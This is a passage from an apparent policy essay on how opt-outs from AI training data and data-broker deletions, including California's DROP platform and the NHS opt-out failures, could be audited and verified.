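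The Markup and CalMatters (2026) designed a test of DROP, California's deletion platform. The test doesn't depend on the statuses brokers report to the state. Before brokers had to start processing deletions, the journalists asked readers to request their data from some of the largest brokers. After the deadline, the readers would ask again and compare the two replies to see whether the data had changed, grown or disappeared.

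This test would reveal a broker that reported a deletion and then sent the same person a full profile. But it works only if brokers answer both requests completely. If a broker can't connect a record with a misspelt surname to the reader, it might leave the record out of both replies, and the test would miss it. The readers are also volunteers, so their results may not be typical.

An earlier investigation by The Markup suggests that outside checks can change what companies do. It found that 35 data brokers had added code that hid their deletion pages from search results. Twelve soon removed the code, and by May 2026 only eight of the 35 were still hiding their pages, according to The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026). Journalists could find this code because every visitor's browser receives it, but they can't inspect training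 data in the same way.

DROP's official audits will go further. Requesters currently rely on brokers' own reports, which can take up to 90 days to appear, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *How DROP works*. The agency, also known as CalPrivacy, drafted detailed audit rules in August 2026. Its *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026) would require brokers that were operating between August 2026 and the end of 2027 to complete their first audit report by 1 November 2028 and to repeat the audit at least every three years.

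The auditor can't have a financial interest in the broker or have helped to build its deletion system. The auditor must test each step, from standardising and hashing to matching, deletion and the list that prevents deleted people's data from being added again. The auditor can't base findings mainly on what managers say or on the existence of a written policy. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the auditor had access to everything requested.

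The draft allows auditors to work from samples, but sets no minimum sample size and no error rate at which a broker fails. A sample of 100 entries could meet the rules and establish very little. The audit also tests whether a broker compared the hashes correctly. A broker that had misspelt Danielle Johnson's surname could pass with her record still on file, because it was right to report no match under DROP's exact-match rule. An AI developer could pass in the same way if its audit measured only whether it had followed its own procedure.

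### The case against unverified opt-outs

The NHS failures are good evidence that an opt-out can fail for years without the people affected noticing. NHS Digital had no obvious motive to lose 150,000 objections, and it apologised when the error became public. If a public body overseen by a regulator can make this mistake, a requester has little reason to assume that an AI developer's process works when they can't see it.

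A company also has a financial reason to do less than it promises. By the earlier estimate, processing a million requests would cost about $2 million to $7 million in computing. If a developer had a 1% chance of being caught ignoring them, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to $700 million before complying became cheaper. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue, so only companies with revenue above $5 billion to $17.5 billion could face a penalty that large. Bad publicity would add to the harm of being caught, but the chance of it would be the same 1%. If audits raised the chance of being caught to 20%, a penalty of $10 million to $35 million would be enough.

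Newton-Rex argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) that opt-outs would fail even if companies honoured them. He is writing about copyright. A photographer, for example, can opt out her own website but not an advertisement on someone else's site that uses her picture. Software that recognises copies would miss altered versions, such as a screenshot of a text. He concludes that opt-outs give rightholders only the "illusion of control".

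A person-level opt-out is supposed to cover every copy, so the first part of this objection applies only to what developers can deliver, since a matcher will miss some copies too. Two of Newton-Rex's other points also apply to person-level opt-outs. Developers train models on synthetic data written by earlier models, so facts from Helen's pages could reach a new model even after the developer had deleted the pages. Models also come out long after their training ends. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out the following March, so someone who opted out that winter would then have seen the release of a model trained on data from before their opt-out.

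Newton-Rex also argues that most people never hear about opt-outs. In one survey of songwriters and publishers, 95% wanted AI companies to ask permission, but when a music library offered its members an opt-out from a training deal, only 10% used it. DROP's 600,000 users are about 1.5% of Californians. Newton-Rex would require permission in advance, which is feasible for a music library. But a developer seeking permission from everyone who appears on a crawled page would first have to identify them all, including those who least want to be identified.

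Requesters also take a privacy risk that copyright owners mostly don't. If Helen discloses private details to improve the matching and the developer ignores her request, she has given up some privacy for no benefit.

### The case for them

An unverified promise can still have legal consequences if it turns out to be false. The publishers' lawyers could consider a misrepresentation claim only because Common Crawl had made statements about removals. A developer that says nothing gives lawyers much less basis for such a claim. Vague wording also weakens the claim, because "We have processed your request" is harder to prove false than "we removed these four addresses from the data for our next model."

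Regulators can also inspect data and systems that requesters can't. The Information Commissioner's Office made the NHS body commit to changes and then sent auditors to check them. European regulators can order an AI developer to give them access to the data it holds, but it is uncertain how often they would use this power to check removals. Ireland's Data Protection Commission keeps its voluntary consultations with AI companies separate from its formal inquiries, and a review before launch can't show how many requests a company later carries out. Audits also have limits, since the NHS auditors approved a system while 150,000 objections were failing to reach it.

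If a company deliberately discards opt-out requests, an engineer who knows about it could tell a regulator or a journalist, and executives have to consider that risk. Whistleblowers are less help with accidents, because employees may not know that a web form has stopped forwarding requests.

The last argument is that an imperfect opt-out is better than none. If Helen thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will run its matcher, and the matcher finds 35 of her 50 pages, she can expect her request to remove 17 or 18 pages on average. She also loses almost nothing by sending only her name and the URLs of pages that are already public, so it makes sense to send that request even to a developer she doesn't trust. It makes much less sense to send such a developer a medical history or a list of former home addresses.

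### What each argument requires

| Argument | Minimum verification it requires |
|---|---|
| Against: nobody can see a breach | An outsider traces requests from the people who made them and samples both removed and kept pages |
| Against: companies gain by doing less | An auditor independent of the company tests against error limits that a regulator has set in advance |
| Against: copies and synthetic text get through | The auditor tests the final training dataset, including altered copies and text that models wrote |
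| For: false promises create liability | The developer states in writing which datasets and models a removal covers, and from what date |
| For: regulators can inspect | The developer keeps its logs and either the dataset or enough records to reconstruct it |
| For: whistleblowers can speak up | Staff have records to point to and legal protection if they report a breach |
| For: partial removal still helps | The developer measures recall on realistic mentions |

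The measures that the defenders need are cheap and don't require an outsider to read any pages in advance. Without these measures, the defenders' case largely fails, because a regulator that arrives two years later can't inspect a dataset that the developer has deleted, and a court can't easily judge a promise that names no dataset. None of the procedures that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and LinkedIn describe publicly commits the company to giving a non-user a written statement of which scraped pages it removed and which models the removal affects.

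Answering the critics' objections requires an independent audit. An auditor could check recall and precision well enough to find a bad matcher by planting pages and reading for a few weeks. Synthetic text is harder to audit, because the auditor would also have to know what the models that wrote it had learned.

Published error rates could meet much of this need, but only if someone other than the developer had checked them. Otherwise, the developer could choose the most flattering definition of an error rate, test only rare names or leave out every mention without a surname. To be useful, the figures would have to give recall and precision separately for common and rare names and for each type of mention, with the sample sizes. They would also have to count lost requests as missed matches, which would make recall zero for the 150,000 NHS patients.

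Audited figures would let a regulator set a minimum standard and would help Helen decide how much to disclose. She couldn't tell from them whether her own pages were gone, since even a matcher with 99% recall would often miss at least one of her 50 pages. For the pages whose addresses she supplied, the developer could report what it did with each one. For the forum post, which she has never seen, an honest developer could give her only the recall it had measured on similar posts, which might be very low.
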